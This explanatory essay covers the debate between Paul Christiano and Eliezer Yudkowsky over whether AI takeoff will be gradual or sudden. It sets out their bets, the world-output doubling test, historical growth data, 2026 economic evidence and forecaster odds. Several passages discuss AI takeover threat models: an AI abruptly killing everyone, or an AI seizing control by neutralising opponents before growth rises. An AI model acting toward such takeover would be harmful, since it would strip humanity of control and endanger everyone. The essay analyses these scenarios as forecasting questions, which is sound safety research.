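# Bets and predictions that test whether AI takeoff will be gradual or sudden

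## What is the dispute, and how can a prediction test it?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The term comes from researchers and writers who expect AI to overtake humans at nearly everything and worry about what happens then. They disagree about how suddenly takeoff will happen. On the gradual view, slightly weaker AI will already have had very large effects before overwhelmingly powerful AI exists. On the sudden view, AI can pass from modest effects to overwhelming power with little in between. Older writings call the first "slow" or "soft" takeoff and the second "fast" or "hard" takeoff, or "foom".

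Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend), is the best-known defender of the gradual view. Katja Grace and her research group, AI Impacts, came to a similar position at about the same time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, has argued for the sudden view since the 2000s.

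A takeoff that is gradual in Christiano's sense could still be over in a few years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead sorted takeoffs by duration, from minutes or days up to decades or centuries, as AI Impacts recounts in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020).

People cared about the answer because they thought it determined what kind of alignment work would be useful. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a gradual takeoff lets researchers test their methods on weaker systems and gives governments some warning, while a sudden one would require a finished theory in advance, with no trial and error.

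### The two views

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. The second is that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would also transform the world, affecting economic growth and military strength nearly as much. If both premises hold, the world should look very strange some years before the most powerful systems arrive.

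Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, which many people regard as the most likely cause of a jump. He and Yudkowsky discussed this at length in a September 2021 conversation, published as a chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano expected AI at some stage to double the pace of the whole research field, then perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. This would be runaway growth, but its beginning would be visible. He reasoned that a system able to cause runaway growth in a day would come years after one able to cause it in a month, so the runaway growth would already have started with the earlier system.

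Christiano expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it came near to overwhelming power. In a field that crowded, it is hard to leap ahead because the cheap improvements have already been made. He thought jumps were possible in areas that had received little investment, and this was how he explained AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. Individual programmers had been setting the records in computer Go before a large laboratory entered the field. Even so, he estimated the jump at only a few years' worth of progress.

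AI Impacts started from the history of technology in general. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group defined a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend, and measured its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seemed rare, though the group had verified around five when it wrote the page and was still looking for more. It then reviewed the arguments for treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability) as an exception and found none convincing, but still considered the question open.

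Yudkowsky mostly accepted the first premise. Anyone who searches the history of an invention will find precursors, he said, but that proves nothing, because a precursor with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the effect. His clearest example is a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom causes some average number of further splittings. If that average is 0.999, the reaction dies away, but if it is 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. The two designs would look nearly identical to an engineer. AI that improves AI could have the same kind of threshold.

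He also gave reasons why weaker AI might have little effect on the economy even if it were quite capable. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads. A vaccine that takes an hour to design instead of a day reaches patients no sooner if approval takes years. So in 2021 he expected the world economy to keep growing at around 5% a year, with nothing unusual in economic statistics, until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

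Much of the argument was about how humans compare with chimpanzees. Human brains have broadly the same design as chimpanzee brains and are only a few times larger, yet humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in general ability. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so it missed easy gains that AI developers, who are trying to make useful products, would find early. Yudkowsky answered that the gains exist all the same, because evolution found a design that generalises far beyond the tasks that shaped it, whatever it was selecting for. Alexander thought Christiano had at least shown that the analogy deserves little weight. That seems right, and it applies to most of the other analogies too. Bitcoin and the atom bomb favour one side, ships and chess engines favour the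 other, and there is no rule for deciding which of them AI resembles.

The two men still disagree about whether technical progress affects the world smoothly or in jumps as it crosses thresholds. Neither was certain of his position. According to Alexander, Christiano gave a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance.

### How the argument turned to predictions

The dispute goes back to late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their main question was whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and a 2013 technical report in which Yudkowsky set out the case for an intelligence explosion. The two debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to Dai and Crowley's encyclopedia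 entry on the debate. Hanson expected a transition spread over decades and many inventors, like the Industrial Revolution, and thought it would begin with computer copies of human brains. Machine learning has since moved much faster than brain copying, so the details of his forecast are less relevant now, but its gradualist part remains relevant.

Ten years later, few people had changed their minds, as Grace said in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, which she published on 24 February 2018 to introduce the collection of arguments at AI Impacts. She could not see why so many thoughtful people expected a jump, so she asked readers to send in anything she had left out. Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" appeared on the same day, and Grace remarked that he had had "basically the same idea at the same time". The essay proposed a criterion for telling gradual takeoff from sudden takeoff, based on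 how fast world output (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) doubles.

The two sides debated properly in the autumn of 2021, in online conversations that MIRI (2021) published as *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Christiano and Yudkowsky first talked on 14 and 15 September and finished on 27 November. Yudkowsky opened with a scathing section-by-section critique of the 2018 essay. He wrote that the people who found such reasoning persuasive were the people caught unprepared by AlphaGo, and later by GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins).

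Christiano objected that people can't accuse others of being surprised unless they have made predictions themselves. He thought Yudkowsky's views had done badly between 2015 and 2020, and he offered to bet on 2025. Yudkowsky was willing to hear proposals but suspected that Christiano had misjudged his expectations. They took until November to find a clear disagreement, which was over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

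### What makes a prediction a test

An event is evidence between two views only if their holders gave it different probabilities beforehand. The measure of its weight is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event was on one view than on the other. An observer who starts with some odds between the views multiplies those odds by the ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

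In an invented example, two people forecast whether, at some point in the next three years, AI will go from worse than a keen amateur to better than every professional at some widely practised skill within twelve months. The one who expects a sudden takeoff gives this a 40% chance, and the one who expects a gradual takeoff gives it 10%. An onlooker starts with one-to-one odds between the two views.

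| Outcome | Gradual view | Sudden view | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Onlooker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jump happens | 10% | 40% | 4, for the sudden view | 2 | 80% sudden |
| No jump | 90% | 60% | 1.5, for the gradual view | 0.58 | 60% gradual |

One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of two, and two bits is a ratio of four. (The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio.) Bits are convenient because the evidence from unrelated predictions can be added instead of multiplied, so three predictions of one bit each make three bits, or eight to one. Moving the onlooker from even odds to a hundred to one takes between six and seven bits, which is more than a single bet between reasonable people is likely to provide.

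In the table, the gradualist gains only about half a bit if there is no jump, because the other side also thought that outcome more likely, and loses two bits if there is one. Both should still welcome the test, because people who disagree and trust their own probabilities each expect to gain on average. By the gradualist's probabilities, the average result is a gain of about a third of a bit for the gradual view (0.9 × 0.58 − 0.1 × 2). By the other side's, it is a gain of nearly half a bit for the sudden view.

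If both had said 40%, the ratio of their probabilities would be one whether or not the jump happened. That is zero bits of evidence, so an onlooker would learn nothing about takeoff. Some of the discussion in 2021 had this problem. Christiano expected AI coding assistants to improve steadily before anything drastic occurred. Yudkowsky agreed that more primitive systems would come first, able to write simple video games or predict protein shapes. The arrival of such systems would therefore not favor either view.

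The dispute is harder to test when one side will not give a number. Yudkowsky's confident claims were about what happens once AI is far beyond human level, and he thought the years before that would be turbulent and hard to predict. Christiano described this as a view that "predicts crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". He accepted that the real disagreement might have no early consequences. In that case, he said, Yudkowsky should not claim credit for the view when AI surprised people, or count those surprises against the gradual view. This rule is fair, and it also means that years of smooth progress don't count against someone who expected smooth progress until the last moment.

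The probabilities also have to come from each side's view of takeoff. A gradualist may think an AI is unlikely to win a Mathematical Olympiad medal merely because the problems look hard for machines. If an AI then wins one, much of the error lies in that judgement about mathematics.

### Bets, forecasts and definitions

A bet for money needs an opponent, a closing date and agreed terms for deciding who won. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records such a bet on the same Olympiad question. Michael Vassar took the other side, most of the conditions came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to rule on any dispute. The odds people accept reveal something about their beliefs, since a sensible person won't bet at even odds on an event they think improbable. But betting money is a poor way to test the disagreement over takeoff,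 because if Yudkowsky's view proved right, the world would end and he could not collect.

A person can make a public forecast without an opponent by writing down a probability and letting others score it later. During the September conversation, Christiano forecast that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would do worse than other companies with a stake in AI because competitors would push down its very high prices. Yudkowsky had no competing forecast, though he thought readers ought to be impressed if Christiano beat the stock market. Christiano agreed that without a counter-forecast it was "just me vs the market". The result could therefore show how well he understood the chip business, but it is only indirect evidence about the gradual view, through his belief that rivals soon close a large lead. No one can compute a likelihood ratio between him and Yudkowsky, because only Christiano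 gave a prediction.

The Olympiad "bet" between Christiano and Yudkowsky was a pair of public forecasts with no money at stake. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded both probabilities before the event and calculated, in bits, how much credit each man should gain or lose.

A criterion only fixes what words mean, so no event can refute it. Christiano's doubling test calls a takeoff gradual if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. This definition was useful because, as AI Impacts observed, most discussion of takeoff had left unclear what would count as one. A criterion becomes a forecast when people assign probabilities to whether it will be met, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did. Christiano thought a four-year doubling would probably come first. Yudkowsky was happy to argue that it would not, provided that an AI consuming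 the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. Their probabilities were much further apart on this question than on the Olympiad, so the answer would be stronger evidence about who was right. But if takeoff were sudden, the answer would come only when the world was already ending.

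## Can economic growth tell a gradual takeoff from a sudden one?

Christiano based his 2018 test on world output because he thought much faster growth would be one of the simplest effects of extremely powerful AI and a good indicator of the others, including large military advantages. Before AI could double output in a year, he expected somewhat weaker AI to raise it by perhaps 50% in a year, and he thought the gap between the two would be years, not months or decades.

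### What the test requires

The four-year doubling must end before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, nearly every takeoff would count as gradual, because a year in which output doubles normally falls within a four-year period in which output more than doubles. Christiano made the same prediction for other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

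Output that doubles in n years grows by an average of 2^(1/n) − 1 a year.

| Time to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The world economy currently grows at about 3% a year. For takeoff to count as gradual under this test, the economy would have to double in four years, which requires average growth about six times as fast. But three years at 3% followed by one year at 90% would also double it, and people watching the statistics would then get only about one year's warning.

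### Has growth ever sped up this much before?

AI Impacts searched history for cases that would count as sudden under the test, once it was adjusted for slower growth in the past. It looked for any period in which world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It used the estimates on Wikipedia, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong.

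It found two cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The second, less certain case is a doubling between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the time farming began. There is no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less, but records from that far back are sparse. The group therefore extrapolated from the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, at which a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

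The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so by this standard it was gradual. The centuries after 1300 come closer to counting as sudden. Output doubled in 300 years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, which rules the case out.

Christiano had described his threshold as roughly high enough to break any plausible historical precedent. When a reader pointed him to the AI Impacts result, he conceded that this was wrong. He was somewhat skeptical of the ancient figures and suspected that later revisions would soften the accelerations, but he accepted that a fourfold speed-up would still not look that crazy. His skepticism is reasonable, because the figures for the earliest periods are mostly population estimates multiplied by an income per person that the compilers assumed to be about constant. The doubling in 4,000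 BC was therefore a doubling of population. Still, people who expect a gradual takeoff can no longer say that nothing like a sudden one has ever happened to the world economy. After the correction, Christiano said that a sudden takeoff would look something like the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

### The odds each side gave

Christiano put the chance of a sudden result at about 30%. He gave only 10–20% to the stranger world that Yudkowsky has in mind. The rest of the 30% was for takeoffs that would count as sudden under the growth test but be unlike the one Yudkowsky describes.

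Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts search, put the probability of a sudden takeoff at 70% in the ordinary sense of "sudden", and at about 85% if the doubling test was the definition. His second figure was higher because a takeoff could be gradual in every way that matters but not show up in economic growth in time.

Christiano's essay had described the sudden view as growth that accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In their chat log, Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that he expected no period of 3,000% growth at all, only ordinary growth until the end. He gave no percentage for his view that there would be no four-year doubling of economic output first, but it seemed to him "massively overdetermined", meaning that several independent reasons each guaranteed it.

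A sudden result would be 2.8 times as probable on Kokotajlo's odds as on Christiano's, which is about one and a half bits of evidence for Kokotajlo. Any other result would favor Christiano by 4.7 to one, or a little over two bits of evidence.

### Smooth progress can still fail the test

Christiano later used a simple model to show how the test works. Suppose people produce 100 units every year. AI starts at 1 unit a year and can replace people at any task, so total output is the sum of the two. The table compares two versions of this economy, one in which AI output triples every year and one in which it grows thirtyfold every year.

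| Year | World output if AI triples | Growth | World output if AI grows thirtyfold | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 2% | 130 | 29% |
| 2 | 109 | 6% | 1,000 | 669% |
| 3 | 127 | 17% | | |
| 4 | 181 | 43% | | |
| 5 | 343 | 90% | | |
| 6 | 829 | 142% | | |

With tripling, total output rises from 103 in year 1 to 343 in year 5, more than doubling in four years. The first one-year doubling begins only then, so the takeoff counts as gradual under the test. With thirtyfold growth, total output rises from 130 to 1,000 in the second year, with no four-year doubling before that, so the takeoff counts as sudden. But in both versions AI output grows by a constant factor each year, and neither includes a threshold or the sudden discovery of a missing insight. They differ only in speed, so a sudden result would not show that Yudkowsky was right about how AI progress works.

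Tripling each year is very close to the dividing line. It only just counts as gradual with the year-end figures above, and it narrowly fails with continuous figures, because the line is then about 2.97 times a year. Even the version that counts as gradual is fast, with growth rising from 6% to 90% in three years.

Christiano believed that AI output was already growing faster than threefold a year when he described this model, and he raised his probability of a sudden result to 40–50%. This did not bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view, because almost all of the probability was now on takeoffs near the dividing line, and his probability of a truly abrupt one had fallen below 10%. The change also makes the test less informative. With Christiano at 45% and Kokotajlo at 85%, a sudden result would provide less than one bit of evidence.

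Christiano did not change his view further because he expected people and AI to be more productive together than the model allows. If an AI can do most of a job but loses its way on long tasks, and a person supplies the missing part, each makes the other far more valuable. Their joint output is then larger than the sum in the table, and AI begins to raise growth earlier. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that AI's weakness at long tasks would be enough, on its own, to make takeoff clearly gradual. The faster AI learns to handle long tasks, the closer actual output comes to the sum in the table.

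### Is growth the right thing to measure?

Kokotajlo wrote the fullest case against the test, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that people who worry about AI should care about the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk. This might come on the day somebody switches on a dangerous system, or years before anything visibly goes wrong. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI progress, but they may need different capabilities and take different lengths of time. A useful technology has to spread through much of the world before output rises noticeably, whereas an AI that is taking control only has to neutralise its opponents.

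Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth did not accelerate much until about 1850. A critic objected that growth was already high by historical standards in 1700. Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because that was when growth first seemed to be taking off, and that the outcome was already settled by then. He became less sure of the example after an objection from Christiano, and he warned readers against relying heavily on such analogies.

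The larger argument did not persuade Christiano. He expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could put a system to work and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. His reasoning depends on businesses adopting AI quickly, and Yudkowsky thought adoption was the weakest part of the gradual view.

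Yudkowsky pointed out that governments could already raise output enormously by opening borders and allowing more houses. They choose not to, and he saw no reason why they would let AI build the houses. Flawless machine translation would not create a single world labor market either, because language is only one of the barriers. He said that world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance. Christiano's essay had already addressed the general point about delay. It argued that since present AI is slow to deploy and extremely powerful AI would be fast, there should be AI in between that takes an intermediate time. This is reasonable for delays that come from the technology, such as the work of fitting it into a business, but less convincing for a legal ban, which can stay in force until somebody is able to get around it.

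Yudkowsky also imagined a case in which Christiano would win under this test. A company uses a language model on social media to persuade voters in a few rich countries to accept open borders and more housing. World output doubles in four years, and more advanced AI then kills everyone anyway. A four-year doubling is useful to alignment researchers only if the AI that caused it is similar enough to the dangerous kind for them to learn from it, and output figures don't measure that similarity.

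The way statisticians add up output when some prices collapse also causes a problem. Suppose people spend half their income on each of two groups of goods and always want the two in the same proportions. If AI makes the first group ten times cheaper, the old bundle costs 55% of what it did, and the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes the first group ten thousand times cheaper, the bundle still costs 50% of what it did, and the same money buys twice as much. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do therefore moves measured output only from 1.8 to 2.0 times its original level.

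For some purposes that is the right answer, because people who are still short of housing or medical care do not yet live in a transformed world. But Christiano also wanted to use output as a proxy for military advantage, and a ten-thousandfold fall in the cost of research or software could shift the balance of power while barely changing total output. He acknowledged this problem, and thought some ways of measuring output would probably show a sudden takeoff and other plausible ways a gradual one, depending mainly on how much they value AI's research on AI. His preferred standard was what alien accountants would conclude if they valued everything on Earth by its future benefits. He thought a sudden takeoff was fairly unlikely by that standard, but it can't be used to settle a bet.

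Kokotajlo proposed dropping growth from the definition. He would call a takeoff gradual to the extent that the years before the point of no return include smaller accidents that serve as warnings, many different kinds of AI systems, several competing groups, wide awareness of the danger, and a generally strange world. This list is much closer to what people preparing for AI need to know, but he admitted that it has no precise rule for deciding the result. The doubling test does have such a rule, which is partly why it is still used.

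### Is there time for a four-year doubling?

A takeoff can also count as sudden under this test simply because it comes soon. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after inflation (Nordqvist 2026, *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*). If those forecasts hold, output would have to grow by about 37% in each of 2028 and 2029 to double over the four years from 2026 to 2029. So anyone who expects AI to reach overwhelming power before 2030 should expect a sudden result, even if they think every step along the way will be small.

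Rob Bensinger of MIRI listed what has to happen for a four-year doubling of the economy to come first. Somebody has to build AI capable of such growth. Neither that AI nor any other line of research can lead to overwhelmingly powerful AI within those four years. Businesses have to apply the AI across a wide range of industries, and regulators have to let them. Yudkowsky made the same complaint in 2021, saying that the AI in Christiano's story has to be general enough to double the economy, yet for four years nobody turns it, or anything else, into something much more general.

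Christiano found the story easy to picture. He thought anyone could list applications of AI that fell well short of superhuman intelligence but were worth trillions of dollars in total, or extend the growth in AI revenue for another five to ten years. In his view, people found the story implausible mainly because they could not imagine the transformation happening in the 2030s instead of the 2020s. He considered the 2030s most likely. This is a fair defense of his forecast, but it implies that the test's result depends on both when powerful AI arrives and how abruptly, which people usually want to treat as separate questions.

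### A lower bar: one year of 10% growth

A weaker version of the test is whether world output will grow by 10% in any single year before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. At that rate, output doubles in a little over seven years. Such growth would be far outside the world economy's normal range, and it could occur well before a four-year doubling is complete. In the example with tripling, growth passes 10% in year 3, two years before the four-year doubling ends.

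The economy with thirtyfold AI growth also clears the lower bar of 10% growth in a year, however. It grows 29% in its first year, although its takeoff is sudden by the doubling test. A year of 10% growth would therefore count heavily against Yudkowsky's expectation of an ordinary economy up to the end, but it would be little evidence on whether Christiano is right that the build-up lasts for years. If no such year ever comes, that could mean a sudden takeoff or that AI never transformed the economy.

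The terms also have to exclude a rebound from a deep recession. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a similar bet on whether real US output per person will rise by at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033. That bet excludes a rebound by measuring growth from the previous peak. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, or about 20%. Such odds may be skewed, since someone who expects the world to end before the bet is due can hardly expect to collect.

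### What the economy shows in late 2026

World growth of 3.1% is far below both thresholds. The effect of AI is easier to look for in the United States, where companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated how much the AI boom has enlarged the American economy. Using a model that Federal Reserve staff have relied on since 1996, he compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centers and computing equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of US output, but it had raised output by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying stock market boom, which makes households feel richer and spend more, brings the gain to about 0.6%, as much as an economy doubling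 in four years would grow in two weeks.

The figure is so small mainly because Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes to imports, which do not add to US output. Servers made abroad do count toward world output, so each dollar spent on the buildout could add more to world output than to US output. The worldwide gain would still be tiny compared with a doubling of world output.

Furman's estimate covers the effects of spending money on AI and deliberately leaves out any gains in worker productivity from AI, which are the subject of Christiano's argument. Furman believes these gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019, according to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.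 He expected annual productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that he saw no AI effect in the productivity figures for 2024 and 2025.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, using data that mostly ran to June. They found that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute most of the change to causes that predate generative AI. Adoption is rising quickly, yet most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

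Furman's account of individual companies, as Feng reports it, explains how this can happen with a technology that works. Some firms are less productive for now because they pay people to find out what AI is good for and have not yet benefited. Most have not adopted it on any scale. Perhaps one in ten has worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Earlier general technologies followed the same pattern, as firms had to reorganise at some cost around steam engines, electric motors and computers before output rose. For this reason, Furman is optimistic about productivity and thinks firms would have years of gains ahead even if the models stopped improving today.

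This gap between what AI can do and what the economy records complicates the test. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem about fluid flow. But they consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable expectation. People in the AI industry tend to expect far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10–15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. If Moll and Imas are right, AI could improve steadily for a decade, with plenty of visible warning, and the output figures would show only a modest rise.

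Ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence for deciding between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky predicted it, but Christiano did not predict a four-year doubling by now, and his most likely date for the transformation is still years away. If AI came close to overwhelming power while growth was still around 3%, that would start to be serious evidence against Christiano. The capabilities that Moll and Imas describe make this scenario easier to imagine than it was in 2018.

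### What forecasters expect

Metaculus users forecast the outcome of the doubling test in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018). In April 2025, 221 forecasters together gave a gradual result a 57% chance, and the figure was the same that October. On a related question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), the forecast was 61% in September 2025, with 45 forecasters. Both forecasts lean slightly toward the gradual view and are close to Christiano's revised odds.

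In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 43% chance that world output would double within some four-year period before 2050 (Kiely, 2020, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*). A gradual result by 2050 requires such a doubling, so its chance can't be higher than 43%. The forecasters who gave a gradual result 57% on the main question may be looking beyond 2050, or they may be ignoring the futures in which growth never takes off. On the second reading, the two numbers together imply about a 25% chance of a gradual result before 2050, an 18% chance of a sudden one, and a 57% chance that output does not double in any four-year period by then. The main question gained only one forecaster between April and October 2025, and its odds predate all of 2026's AI developments.

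## Why did the two sides find so little to bet on?

Christiano and Yudkowsky took more than two months in 2021 to find a question on which their probabilities clearly differed. They disagreed strongly about how important technologies arise, but most of the consequences of that disagreement were far in the future or hard to measure.

### What would have surprised each of them

Christiano relied on a rule about crowded fields, where many well-funded groups already compete to improve the same thing. He stated it in early November, in a conversation with Yudkowsky about recent AI results. He said that if many people are working on something and it has been improving slowly and steadily, a giant jump would surprise him, and he would expect most of the progress to come in other ways. He also thought that many people usually work on things that are worth a lot of money. Transformative AI (AI that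 changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) would be worth an enormous amount, so he expected the field to be very crowded in the last stretch towards it.

He measured surprise by comparing the payoff with the spending. If companies spent $1 billion a year developing a technology and it suddenly began to earn $1 billion a year, he would not be very surprised. But he found it crazy to imagine somebody spending $1 billion and then taking in $100 billion a year, or spending $100 million and taking over the world. If total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's, because a newcomer with that much money could leap past everyone else.

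Christiano's view allowed for jumps in neglected fields, so few events in 2021 could count heavily against it. He thought that even language modelling, one of the busier parts of AI, was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. He was more confident in his view when the stakes were higher. A big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would seriously challenge it, and fewer such cases would be needed if the applications were closer to transformative AI.

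In a series of talks that ended on 24 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how large an improvement a single clever idea could bring. Christiano said he would be very surprised to see, within a few years, an idea that helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. Christiano guessed that its gain had been smaller than that, but then looked at the original paper and found gains of roughly tenfold on English–French translation and a hundredfold on English–German. He counted this as evidence against his view but kept his forecast that such gains would shrink as fields grew. He said that a tenfold saving in computing on machine translation in the following year would count significantly against him.

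Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might come from a place where few people were investing. In his first talk with Christiano, he gave the examples of the Wright brothers' aircraft, which accounted for little of the money then being spent on travelling machines, and the first atomic pile, which was a small part of all military research. He said a trillion dollars could go into AI while the system that ends the world was "a weird prototype off to one side". He argued that Christiano's view requires that nobody can spend a billion dollars on the crucial path before someone else has spent a hundred million on it. He did not rule this out, and he could even imagine the crucial path being where most of the money was going, but he objected to treating this as the default.

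He also argued that investors might neglect general AI because the advantages of general intelligence appear late. A thousand years ago cheetahs were still faster than humans, so an investor who cared only about speed would have kept improving cheetahs. By the time humans could build something faster, they had already taken over. Investors might likewise fund specialised AI because early general systems would be worse at each job that pays. Christiano replied that the comparison leaves out research. A mediocre general AI would be extremely valuable for speeding up research, especially on AI, years before it could take over the world, and the evolution of cheetahs had no equivalent. His reply depends on weak general systems being useful to researchers, which people can check long before AI could take over.

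Bensinger asked why the history of other technologies should matter. If some algorithm can reason as well as a human scientist without enormous computing power, that is a fact about computer science, and it would be true even if ships and bridges had improved in leaps. The researcher Carl Shulman answered that history shows how lumpy useful ideas tend to be. With thousands or millions of people contributing, the lumps have mostly averaged out, in computer science as elsewhere. AI might well speed up its own development very quickly, he said, but a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle". This argument gives the history of ships and bridges some weight as a base rate, but it can't rule out that AI is an exception, which Yudkowsky said he expected it to be.

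Yudkowsky and Christiano could look at the same past invention and disagree about which stage of its development AI today resembles. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, illustrated this with the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. For Yudkowsky, that flight corresponds to the arrival of AGI, which is still to come. For Christiano, it corresponds to something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom, and the present corresponds to the decades in which engineers turned a weak early aircraft into an industry.

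### Where does a crowded field end?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that the result of Christiano's rule depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. When a small startup succeeds where large companies have failed, as sometimes happens, a defender of the rule can say that the field was uncrowded because only the startup was working on that particular problem. But one could also draw the boundary around software as a whole, which is crowded. Similarly, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers started, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. After a sudden takeoff, a defender could say that the new method responsible for it, "Technology X", was an uncrowded field even though AI as a whole was crowded.

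Christiano answered by defining a field by its goal instead of its method. If a result is obviously very valuable, many people will pursue it by every approach they can think of. He would therefore be surprised if a technology few people were working on rapidly overtook the best existing one at any task people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money. He said a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a big field, people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up, so observers can track the progress of both and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples.

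Kosoy accepted part of this, agreeing that a small team with a promising result would attract a lot of money and grow. But that might give only a short warning, because a technology goes from idea to laboratory result to commercial product, and AI might become dangerous before the last stage. Kosoy also doubted that averaging over a broad field captures what matters. The Manhattan Project may have been a small jump for military technology as a whole, but its effect was far out of proportion to the size of that jump.

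Christiano's reply makes the rule usable for bets if both sides name the task and the measure in advance. It is less helpful after an event that nobody thought to measure. Christiano expected that Yudkowsky would call some new application a leap, and that he himself would answer that the application was not worth much and nobody had been trying to improve it. They had such an argument in November over a program that learned Atari games from unusually little play.

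### Why their near-term forecasts looked alike

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected ordinary trends to continue for a while. Yudkowsky summed up his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both also knew about superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, and were inclined to forecast the next few years by extending current trends in a straight line.

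Yudkowsky imagined how he and Christiano would fail to agree on a bet. Suppose AI has been taking less and less time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them. Christiano would say that he expected this trend to continue. Yudkowsky would object that the trend was his own, and that Christiano's theory should have predicted a constant time. Christiano would reply that anyone may follow the data. They would then have the same forecast and nothing to bet on.

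Yudkowsky thought betting might be easier if neither side could look at the graphs. Given only the figures for 2010 and 2011, for example, each would have to forecast from his theory. But they both knew too much about AI for this to be practical. Cotra suggested taking a basket of benchmarks and betting on how many would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted they could agree on what counts as a break. He also expected researchers to aim at the benchmarks themselves, which can keep scores on trend even when the ability they are supposed to measure is not. He thought people's impressions of a system's intelligence would be harder to game, but also much harder to bet on.

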